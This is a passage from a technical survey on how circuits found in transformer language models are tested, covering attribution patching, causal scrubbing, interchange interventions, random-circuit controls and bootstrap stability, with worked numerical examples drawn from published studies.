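where z and z′ are u's outputs on the normal and corrupted prompts. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change at the normal value. If the loss is flat there but rises steeply further on, EAP gives the connection a score near zero, although actually corrupting it would do a lot of damage.

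Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several inputs made by blending the token embeddings of the corrupted and normal prompts in different proportions. They found that five steps were enough. The blends weaken all routes together, so the method may detect some OR connections that EAP misses.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, whose graph has 32,491 connections, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections, partly because EAP scored the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer too low. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a normalised faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real activation patching soon passed 0.8.

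Earlier work often judged a search method by how many parts of a hand-made circuit it recovered, and EAP did well by that standard. Hanna and colleagues used faithfulness instead, because a circuit can contain most of the right heads and still fail if it lacks one crucial connection. Their comparison of circuits across tasks supports this choice, since it found a difference in faithfulness that a single overlap figure cannot capture. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task.

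A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, and Hanna and colleagues say they would like to prove their circuits complete but cannot. They ranked connections by the absolute value of their scores to keep those that work against the right answer. Even so, on the category task, one version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit where real activation patching did not. They suspect this version may have done so by leaving out important heads that lower the model's performance.

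## Testing what each part is said to compute

A circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal even if the explanation is wrong about what its parts do. For example, an invented model receives three numbers from 1 to 6 and answers whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. Part A checks the second number, part B checks the first, and part D answers yes if either check succeeds. Part C processes the third number and has no effect on the answer. A researcher correctly identifies A, B and D as the circuit, but thinks that A checks the first number and B checks the second.

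This circuit passes all three tests from the previous section. It gives the same answers as the full model, it still does so when the researcher removes the same parts from both, and removing A or B causes errors. The mistake can't affect these results, because the formulas use only the list of parts, not the jobs assigned to them. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues likewise say that ablation in general is suited to testing which components matter, but not what information they process.

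Two methods swap activations between inputs to test whether each part of a circuit computes what it is said to compute. Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the explanation is right, while interchange interventions make swaps that should change the output in a way the explanation predicts.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues developed causal scrubbing in 2022 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researcher starts by writing the explanation as a formal hypothesis, which consists of:

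- a graph of the model's computation, which the researcher may regroup as long as it still gives the same outputs
- a second graph, the interpretation, with nodes such as "the first number is greater than 3"
- a mapping from each node of the interpretation to the part of the model that is supposed to compute it.

Any part of the model without a counterpart in the interpretation is assumed not to matter.

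The next step is to rewrite the model as a tree. Normally, a single input feeds every part of the model. In the tree, each route from the input to the output has its own copy of the input, so the researcher can give A one input and B another. If all the copies are the same, the tree's output is the model's normal output. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input at random and note the right answer.
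2. For each part that feeds the output and is supposed to matter, pick a random input that gives the matching node of the interpretation the same value as the reference input does.
3. Do the same for the parts that feed those parts, matching the newly picked input instead of the reference. Continue back to the start of the model.
4. For parts that are not supposed to matter, use activations from a random input.
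5. Run the tree with these inputs and compare its output with the right answer for the reference input.

Unimportant parts that feed the same node share one random input. If the algorithm sampled each of them separately, the result would depend on how finely the researcher had divided the graph.

In the invented model, suppose the reference input is (5, 1, 2), so the right answer is yes. D gets another input for which the answer is yes, such as (2, 6, 4), where the first number is not above 3 but the second is. The researcher thinks A checks the first number and B checks the second. A therefore gets a random input whose first number is also not above 3, such as (1, 2, 3), and B gets one whose second number is above 3, such as (1, 4, 6). If the researcher were right, A would output no, B would output yes, and D would correctly output yes. But A actually checks the second number in its input,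 which is 2, and B checks the first number in its input, which is 1, so both output no and the final answer is wrong.

After many such runs, the researcher calculates

share of loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

where L_model is the intact model's loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_shuffled is the loss when the model's outputs are compared with the right answers to other, randomly chosen inputs. For this example, we can use the error rate as the loss. The intact model makes no errors. The answer is yes for three quarters of inputs, so shuffling gives an error rate of 37.5%. With the roles of A and B reversed, the scrubbed model's output is unrelated to the reference input, so its error rate is also 37.5% and the hypothesis recovers 0%. The correct hypothesis recovers 100%. A hypothesis that is right about A but says B doesn't matter gives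 an error rate of 25% and recovers 33%.

### A transformer that checks parentheses

Chan and colleagues first tried the method on a three-layer transformer, with two heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model was right on 99.99% of the random strings they used. Their earlier work had suggested that it reads each string from right to left and tracks a height, which rises at each ")" and falls at each "(". A string is balanced if the height ends at zero (the count test) and never drops below zero (the horizon test). In their explanation, heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count test's result to the position where the model gives its answer, and head 2.1 carries the horizon test's result there.

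| Hypothesis | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 do the count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 88% | 88% |
| The count test also requires the string to start with "(" | 93% | 91% |
| As above, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on head 0.0 for the count | 88% | 87% |
| As in the second row, and head 2.1 combines a separate horizon test at each position | 77% | 85% |
| As above, with the horizon test adjusted to fit head 0.0's attention | 84% | 88% |
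| The accounts of all three heads combined | 72% | 82% |

The first refinement came from looking at individual strings. Some strings, such as ")(()", have equal numbers of the two symbols but start with the wrong one. They pass the count test, but head 2.0's output for them pointed towards "unbalanced". Adding the condition about the first symbol raised the score from 88% to 93%. Chan and colleagues note that they would not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing. The simpler test gives the same result as the better one on most strings, and causal scrubbing barely lowers the score when a hypothesis uses a feature closely correlated with the right one.

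The fall to 77% has a different cause. To test the position-by-position account, the algorithm draws a separate string for each of up to 40 positions. Evidence of imbalance at one position is enough for head 2.1 to push the model towards "unbalanced". If the hypothesis is slightly wrong about what counts as such evidence, at least one of the draws will often contain some. The scrubbed model therefore classified many balanced strings as unbalanced. Head 0.0 gives some attention to positions on the left, whereas Chan and colleagues had assumed that it attends only to the current position and those to its right. Adjusting the horizon test for this raised the score to 84%.

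These percentages look better than they should because the baseline is poor. The shuffled model is wrong 39% of the time and very confident, which gives it a loss of 4.30. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and simply giving every string a 26% chance of being balanced would produce a loss of about 0.57 (using natural logarithms), which the formula would count as 87% recovered. The combined hypothesis has a loss of 1.22, which is worse than this guess. It still captures something about the model, since its accuracy is 82% and always answering "unbalanced" would score about 74%. Chan and colleagues say that the percentage means little as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses. Even the comparisons can be close. The hypothesis that heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on head 0.0 recovered 88%, but replacing head 0.0's output on those routes with its output on a random string still recovered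 84%.

### Testing the standard account of induction heads

The second study, by Chan and colleagues, tested the usual explanation of Induction Heads in a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP layers. According to that explanation, a Previous Token Head records at each position which token came before it, and an Induction Head uses this record to find and copy the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence.

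They identified two induction heads from their attention patterns and measured the loss after tokens where induction tends to help. Giving these two heads a different text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 increase, so they are not comparable with the parentheses scores.

The usual explanation implies that an Induction Head's queries depend only on the current token, its keys only on the Previous Token Head, and its values only on the token it copies. Scrubbing all other influences from one of these at a time recovered 51% for the queries, 79% for the keys and 90% for the values. Scrubbing all three together recovered 35%.

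Chan and colleagues then looked for what they had left out. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way. Including the average effect of all the first-layer heads raised the score to 62%. Letting the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%, probably because induction is stronger when several tokens in a row match.

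The hypothesis that recovered 91% left four first-layer heads unscrubbed in the queries and keys: the Previous Token Head and three heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. It specifies very little about what those four heads do. A more specific version, which treats the three heads as if they attended only to the current token and again uses an average attention pattern for the Previous Token Head, recovered 86%. Adding a simple rule for when the Previous Token Head behaves differently, such as after a quotation mark, raised this to 89%.

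The 35% result is a reason for caution about the IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues assigned its Induction Heads and Previous Token Heads their usual roles without the weight-level analysis that would confirm them. The result comes from a different, smaller model, so it doesn't show that those roles are wrong in GPT-2 small. Researchers who had previously published on induction heads roughly predicted the low score when Chan and colleagues described the experiment to them, so at least some specialists already regarded the usual explanation as a simplification.

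### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing mostly checks that certain swaps make no difference. An explanation should also predict what happens when a swap does make a difference, and the theory of causal abstraction provides a way to test this. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The matching between variables and parts is called an alignment. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) shows that ablation, activation patching and causal scrubbing can all be described in these terms.

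Stanford AI Lab illustrates the idea with a small network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the first two to get an intermediate sum S, then adds the third. The proposed alignment matches S with one of the network's hidden units, L3.

To test this, the researcher first works out what the algorithm predicts. For the numbers 1, 3 and 5, S is 4 and the answer is 9. For 4, 5 and 6, S is 9 and the answer is 15. Putting the second S into the first calculation gives 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then runs the network on both sets of numbers and copies L3's activation from the second run into the first. This is an interchange intervention. The result depends on what L3 carries:

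| What L3 carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The first number only | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

An output of 14 would support the hypothesis. An output of 12 would refute it but fit two of the alternatives, so the researcher would need to try other numbers to tell them apart.

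Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps for which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. A network can do its task perfectly and still score below 100%, because it may use a different algorithm. On a yes-or-no task, many swaps will match the prediction by chance, so an accuracy of 60% may be very weak evidence that the network uses the proposed algorithm.

Some false explanations still score 100%. The odd-or-even model described at the start carries only parity, but every swap gives the answer we would expect if the model added the digits. Causal scrubbing can't detect this mistake either. Chan and colleagues say their method tests only whether inputs are interchangeable, which is a weaker claim than saying an activation represents a particular value.

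### Distributed alignment search

A variable such as S is rarely stored in a single neuron of a language model. It is more likely to be spread across many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search looks for the right combination of neurons by learning a rotation R of the activation space. After the rotation, the first k coordinates are supposed to hold the variable and nothing else. The activation for a swap is

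h′ = R⁻¹ · (R · h_base, with its first k coordinates taken from R · h_source)

Here, h_base is the activation in the run the researcher wants to change, and h_source is the activation from the other run. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only R, so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

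*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) points out that this test largely omits a requirement of the theory. The formal definition of causal abstraction requires a rule for reading the value of every variable from the activations. In the odd-or-even model, no such rule could recover a 7 from an activation that contains only "odd", so the false explanation fails the formal definition. It would still pass the test, because the search relies on the outputs.

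### Cost, vagueness and errors that cancel

One practical objection to causal scrubbing is the amount of work it takes, because even GPT-2 small has millions of routes from input to output. Chan and colleagues reduce the number by grouping parts together. For example, one of their early hypotheses about the parentheses model divided it into five computations. But testing a group doesn't show how the parts inside it work. Both of their studies also used very small models. Even the circuits in specially trained sparse models, covered later, have fallen short of a full causal scrubbing test.

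Causal abstraction has a similar problem because the number of possible alignments is enormous. Stanford AI Lab suggests finding promising candidates with methods that need less computation, such as training a small classifier to read the variable from each part of the network. Another option is to train the network from the start to follow the chosen algorithm, but that doesn't help explain a model that already exists.

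A more serious objection is that a hypothesis can be too vague to fail. The hypothesis that the whole model matters recovers 100% of the loss, because it allows no swaps that could change the result. Chan and colleagues prefer the more specific hypothesis when scores are equal, but they don't define specificity. They also let researchers rewrite the model's graph in any way that preserves its outputs, and they acknowledge this freedom as one of the method's biggest theoretical problems. The best practical response is to report a series of increasingly specific hypotheses with their scores, as the induction study did. Readers can then see how much of a 91% score depends on parts that the researchers left unexplained.

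The score is also an average, so errors on different prompts can cancel, as they can in the faithfulness gap. Chan and colleagues considered comparing the full range of outputs instead, but decided against it. Researchers would then have to explain the model's random errors as well, and matching every output still wouldn't prove that the explanation of the internals is right. These are reasonable grounds for not requiring a perfect match, but they don't justify omitting how much the losses vary across prompts.

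A score can also rise when it should not. In the parentheses study, Chan and colleagues took the hypothesis that had recovered 77% and made it more specific, which allows more swaps and should normally lower the score. They split head 2.1's input at each position into terms, which the algorithm drew from different strings. The score rose to 81% with two terms and 84% with four. Chan and colleagues think mixing the terms weakened the evidence of imbalance that the original hypothesis failed to account for, so the errors became less visible. They don't consider either increase legitimate.

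They propose letting an adversary demand any swap that the hypothesis allows. A hypothesis that allows the terms to be drawn from different strings must also allow them all to be drawn from the same string, which brings the score back to 77%. Each hypothesis would then be judged by its worst result. This is stricter and fairer than random sampling, but someone still has to find the worst swaps.

### Patches that work through a dormant route

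Distributed alignment search can find a direction that controls a behaviour when changed, even though the model never uses that direction to produce the behaviour. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later part of the model uses it. Setting the second to 1 would make the model choose a plural verb, but it is 0 on every normal prompt. The activation is therefore (−1, 0) for a singular subject and (1, 0) for a plural one.

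The search tries the diagonal direction, halfway between the two coordinates. Replacing the singular prompt's value along this direction with the plural prompt's value adds (1, 1) to the activation, which becomes (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the model produces a plural verb, as predicted. The swap uses a signal that the model does not use to switch on a route that is normally inactive, but the researcher would conclude that the diagonal carries grammatical number.

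The mistake is easy to detect in this example because swapping the whole activation gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the verb. If swapping part of an activation changes the behaviour but swapping all of it does not, the researcher has good reason to suspect a dormant route.

Wu and colleagues replied that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also reject explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the searches had been trained and evaluated. The two groups disagree about how common illusions are and what should count as one, but the arithmetic above holds either way, so a comparison with the full swap is still worth making.

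### When the alignment does the work

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which assumes that each variable occupies its own set of directions in the activation space. Some features don't seem to be stored like this, so it would be natural to allow more flexible alignments. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on flexibility, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that does the task. The result depends on five assumptions:

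1. The set of possible inputs is countable, which is true of text.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always give different activations.
3. At every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the variables of the algorithm.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

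Since the activations still contain the whole input, a flexible alignment can reconstruct that input and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can compute the answer that the algorithm predicts and set the activation to one that makes the rest of the network produce that answer. The network then passes the test whether or not it uses the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable for language models, though they accept that the second and third can fail. The theorem shows that a perfect alignment exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one or that the alignment will work on new inputs.

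Their experiments show that training often finds such an alignment. They used a simplified IOI algorithm with a single variable that records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tried to align it with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a reversible neural network as the alignment. It reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. These models don't satisfy the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

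The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer alignment network, accuracy was nearly perfect at every training stage tested, including the start. With a rotation, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only once training had finished. This suggests that accuracy with the rotation reflects something about the model, while accuracy with the eight-layer network mostly reflects that network's own ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this view but say they can't justify it formally. The rotation sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task.

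When Sutter and colleagues trained a learned alignment on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. New names are therefore a much harder test than new sentences with the same names. Another useful check is to repeat the search on a model with random weights. If the alignment scores as well there as on the trained model, its score is not evidence of what the trained model learned.

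Sutter and colleagues recommend a rotation when there is reason to believe the features are linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, the classifiers used to read information from activations, and never settled it.

The result doesn't affect swaps of whole heads or layers, because these involve no learned alignment that could do the task. Quirke's test of the supposed "add" signal in clock arithmetic was a swap of this kind. But swapping a whole head is often too coarse a test. If a head carries both a name and its position, for example, swapping its output changes both, and the researcher can't tell which caused the effect.

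## Controls, sampling error and new inputs

Sutter and colleagues exposed the weakness of flexible alignments by testing them on models with random weights. Other scores need similar checks. Before relying on a score, researchers have to find out what a wrong circuit would have scored and how much the score would change with different prompts.

### What a score has to beat

Suppose a circuit of 200 edges recovers 60% of a model's logit difference. That is some evidence for the circuit if random circuits of the same size recover nothing, but the search has found very little if they typically recover 55%.

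The random circuits should resemble the candidate in more than size. Randomly chosen edges often don't connect the input to the output, so *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) builds its random circuits from complete paths through the model. Li and Subramani matched the numbers of attention heads and MLP layers to the candidate's, so that they never compared a circuit made mostly of MLP layers with one made mostly of heads.

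A rank test turns the comparison into a probability. Say a researcher scores the candidate and 100 random circuits, and 5 of the random ones do at least as well as the candidate. If the candidate were just another random circuit, it would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. Its chance of coming sixth or better would be

p = (1 + number of random circuits that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random circuits) = 6/101 ≈ 0.06

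This is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Adding the ones includes the candidate itself in the count. Otherwise, a candidate that beat all 100 random circuits would get p = 0, which no finite sample can justify. The lowest possible value is therefore 1/101 with 100 random circuits and 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20.

A p-value of 0.06 means that about 6% of random circuits would score at least as well as the tested circuit, not that the circuit has a 6% chance of being wrong. Beating random circuits is weak evidence for a circuit that someone found by searching for a high score. If the researcher used the same prompts for the search and the test, even a meaningless circuit may pass. Someone who tests 20 meaningless circuits at the 0.05 level should expect one to pass.

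Researchers can test whether the search itself can be trusted by running the whole search again where there is nothing to find, for example on a model with untrained weights or on prompts with shuffled answers. Random circuits don't test this. As a third kind of control, researchers can measure performance on unrelated tasks to check whether removing a circuit damages only its own task.

### Explanations where there is nothing to explain

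In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for them, so some looked significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. One experiment trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using activations from BERT and from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on the trained model did better than chance at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Even a random network's activations carry some information about which words are in the text, and that is often enough to tell whether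 a review is positive. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

These experiments are about probes, not circuits, but the paper also cites a study by Méloux and others that found circuits even in toy networks with random weights. The paper recommends choosing the control to suit the question. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference, while randomising a single block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned. A checkpoint from early in training can show whether the supposed mechanism appears before the model can do the task.

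An untrained model is harder to use as a control for circuits because it can't do the task. Its logit difference is close to zero, so the percentage that a circuit recovers is meaningless. Researchers can instead measure how closely a circuit matches the untrained model's own outputs. If the search finds small, faithful circuits in the untrained model too, finding one in the trained model is weak evidence of a learned mechanism.

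### Hypothesis tests on six published circuits

Shi and colleagues developed a statistical test for each of three ideals: a circuit should perform as well as the model, removing it should eliminate the model's ability to do the task, and it should contain no redundant edges.

- **Equivalence.** On each prompt, either the circuit or the full model gets the higher task score. If they are equivalent, each should win about half the time. The circuit fails if its win rate is significantly outside the range from 40% to 60%.
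- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores on the same prompts.
- **Minimality.** The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one edge of that path and record the change in score. Many repetitions show how much the score changes when a presumably useless edge goes. Each real edge should matter more than 90% of these useless ones, and the circuit fails if at least one edge falls significantly short.

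The tests covered four circuits that researchers had found in trained models and two known in advance. The two known circuits came from Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights.

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of "x" | Compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
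| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they look, because the test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half would pass. Passes also need some caution, because in all three tests a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against it, so testing on fewer prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests.

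The minimality failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues removed edges one after another, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had found no unnecessary heads in the IOI circuit, but they used a more lenient test and did not examine edges.

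Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests against 100 random circuits. To pass a circuit, they needed evidence that it was more faithful than over 90% of random circuits, which by a binomial calculation means more faithful than at least 96 of the 100. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit of that size will usually still lack some edge that the task needs, so the result is not very surprising, but it does show that the published circuits are far better than chance.

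In the removal tests, ablating the entire model by resampling did less damage on IOI and Greater-Than than ablating only the circuit. A likely reason is that a fully resampled model behaves as it normally would on the other prompt, while a partly resampled one has to combine signals from two prompts. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

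### Drawing the prompts again

Search algorithms work from a sample of prompts, and a different sample may produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuit is likely to vary. They first ablated the edges of GPT-2 small one at a time on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

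They then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples of each data set. A bootstrap sample has as many prompts as the original but draws them with replacement, so it repeats some and omits others. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits combined. The average was 0.56 over three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Two circuits of 20 edges each have that index when they share about 14 edges.

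Some of this instability comes from circuits that approximate the model poorly. The bootstrapped circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts, and two poor approximations can easily differ from each other. Changing the search settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model produced circuits with the same problem. On IOI, these circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about circuits that reproduce the behaviour.

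The result for Greater-Than is harder to dismiss. One version of EAP-IG, which summed scores across prompts and used average activations as replacements, found a circuit of 28 edges. Another version, which took the median score and used activations from corrupted prompts, found a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits shared only 3 edges, although their outputs disagreed with the full model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts.

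Méloux and colleagues recommend that every circuit study report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The index counts all edges equally, so a circuit whose core edges are stable could still score below 0.8 if its peripheral edges vary. A high score also doesn't show that the circuit is correct, because a biased method can find the same wrong circuit every time.

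Better estimates reduce part of the variation. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the way from the corrupted prompt to the normal one. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a method called CEAP, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step:

score = Σ_k (gradient at step k) · (activation at step k+1 − activation at step k)

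Suppose the path has two steps. The activation rises from 0 to 1 during the first, when the gradient is 4, and stays at 1 during the second, when the gradient is 0. CEAP gives 4·1 + 0·0 = 4. EAP-IG gives 1 · (4 + 0)/2 = 2, because it averages in the gradient from the second step, when the activation didn't change. In tests on four models, circuits that CEAP found from different samples overlapped about as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

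### The assumption of a single mechanism

Most of these algorithms score each edge on every prompt and then average the scores. This makes sense only if the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Suppose the model uses route A on half of them and route B on the other half, and each edge has an effect of 2 on the prompts where the model uses it and 0 on the rest. Every edge on either route averages 1, so the search returns one circuit containing both routes. This circuit is faithful on every prompt, but the model never uses all of it on any one prompt. Averaging can also hide an edge. If an edge has an effect of +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the others, its average is zero and the search drops it, even though it has an effect on every prompt.

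*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates the problem by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a given box. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits containing 5% of the edges of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

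| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. A researcher could not have told from the scores that the mixture contained two tasks.

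The same study then looked for several mechanisms within a single task. It made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on other variants of the same task. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits carried over, and in 7 pairs neither did. Entity binding supplied 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Circuits carried over less often in IOI, where both did in 3 of 21 pairs and neither did in 4.

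One of the clearest failures came from changing which object the question was about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts written from several templates. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups that matched the templates, and the groups shared almost no edges. They argue that, because people can phrase a task in endless ways, finding a comprehensive circuit for it may be impossible. Training models with sparse weights did not clearly solve the problem.

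That conclusion depends too heavily on overlap. Circuits with different edges may still implement the same mechanism, and in the study of task variants, overlap was a poor guide to whether a circuit for one variant worked on another. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one. Méloux and colleagues also found an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased data sets, but they did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, and averaging over whole data sets may have hidden differences between individual phrasings.

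A circuit found on one template is evidence only about that template until someone tests it on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* suggests grouping prompts by their edge scores before the search, then finding a circuit for each group. The groups are only hypotheses about where the mechanism changes, so the researcher still has to test whether each circuit fails on the other groups' prompts.

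### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

To measure consistency within a task, Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts by taking the 10% of components with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit with the attribution method EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP.

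High consistency does not show that a circuit's components matter. The circuits for Boolean logic problems were consistent, but ablating them did little more damage than ablating a matched random set. Ablating heads and MLP layers from the circuit clearly did more damage than ablating the random set on each of the other five tasks.

It also does not establish that the circuit is specific to the task. Ablating another task's circuit often did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers make up about 4% of the components but as much as 41% of a circuit.

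Individual neurons gave the opposite result. Ablating a task's own neurons reduced performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons, so these circuits were specific. But the neurons that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits made up only about 4% of a typical circuit, so a list of them would omit nearly all the neurons selected by the search for a given prompt.

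The choice of search method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for the circuits EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task. Interpreting either method's circuit would be unwise without checking which parts both methods find.

### Failures on single prompts

Averages can also hide prompts on which a circuit fails badly. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness on a single prompt as the distance between the circuit's normalised faithfulness and 1. Like Miller and colleagues, they trace extreme values to prompts where the full model's own score is small, and they consider these values mostly harmless. For example, if the model's score changes by 0.1 between the corrupted prompt and the normal one, and the circuit's changes by 0.6, the unfaithfulness is 5, although the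 two changes differ by only 0.5. If the model's score changes by 4 and the circuit's by 2, the unfaithfulness is only 0.5, but the failure is more serious because the changes differ by 2.

Wu and colleagues are right that a huge ratio need not mean a broken circuit, which is a reason to report the absolute error as well. The worst prompts still deserve attention, especially those on which the model shows the behaviour strongly and the circuit does not.

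A random test set can only put an upper limit on how often a circuit fails. If a circuit passes on all 200 test prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), and that limit applies only to prompts of the same kind. For example, the entity-binding circuit fails on questions about the eighth box, which testing it only on the first box would not have revealed, however many questions were used. Miller and colleagues want researchers to report the worst case, and finding it requires a deliberate search that varies length, position, names and wording.

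### Six checks in one toolkit

Few studies run all these controls, partly because the code for them is scattered. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a library from the company Lexsi Labs that applies six checks to a circuit.

| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Faithfulness when signals from outside the circuit come from a corrupted prompt |
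| Ablation | Faithfulness when zeros or averages replace everything outside |
| Stability | Agreement between circuits found from different samples of prompts |
| Robustness | The circuit's score after paraphrasing, added distractions or changes of name |
| Baseline comparison | The circuit's score against random circuits and circuits chosen by the size of their weights |
| Generalisation | The circuit's score on a related task, such as IOI with two sentences of context |

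An optional seventh check repeats the search and measures whether changes to the model based on the circuit have a consistent effect.

Running these six checks together should make selective reporting harder, but none of them tests whether removing the circuit leaves performance on unrelated tasks intact, or whether the circuit's parts do the jobs assigned to them. The robustness check divides the circuit's score on altered prompts by its score on the originals. If a distraction also weakens the full model's answer, this ratio falls even though the circuit still matches the model. Researchers should therefore report the full model's score on the same altered prompts.

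### Models with known answers

Researchers can test their methods most directly on models whose circuits they already know, such as those compiled with Tracr. InterpBench instead provides models trained to implement circuits chosen in advance.

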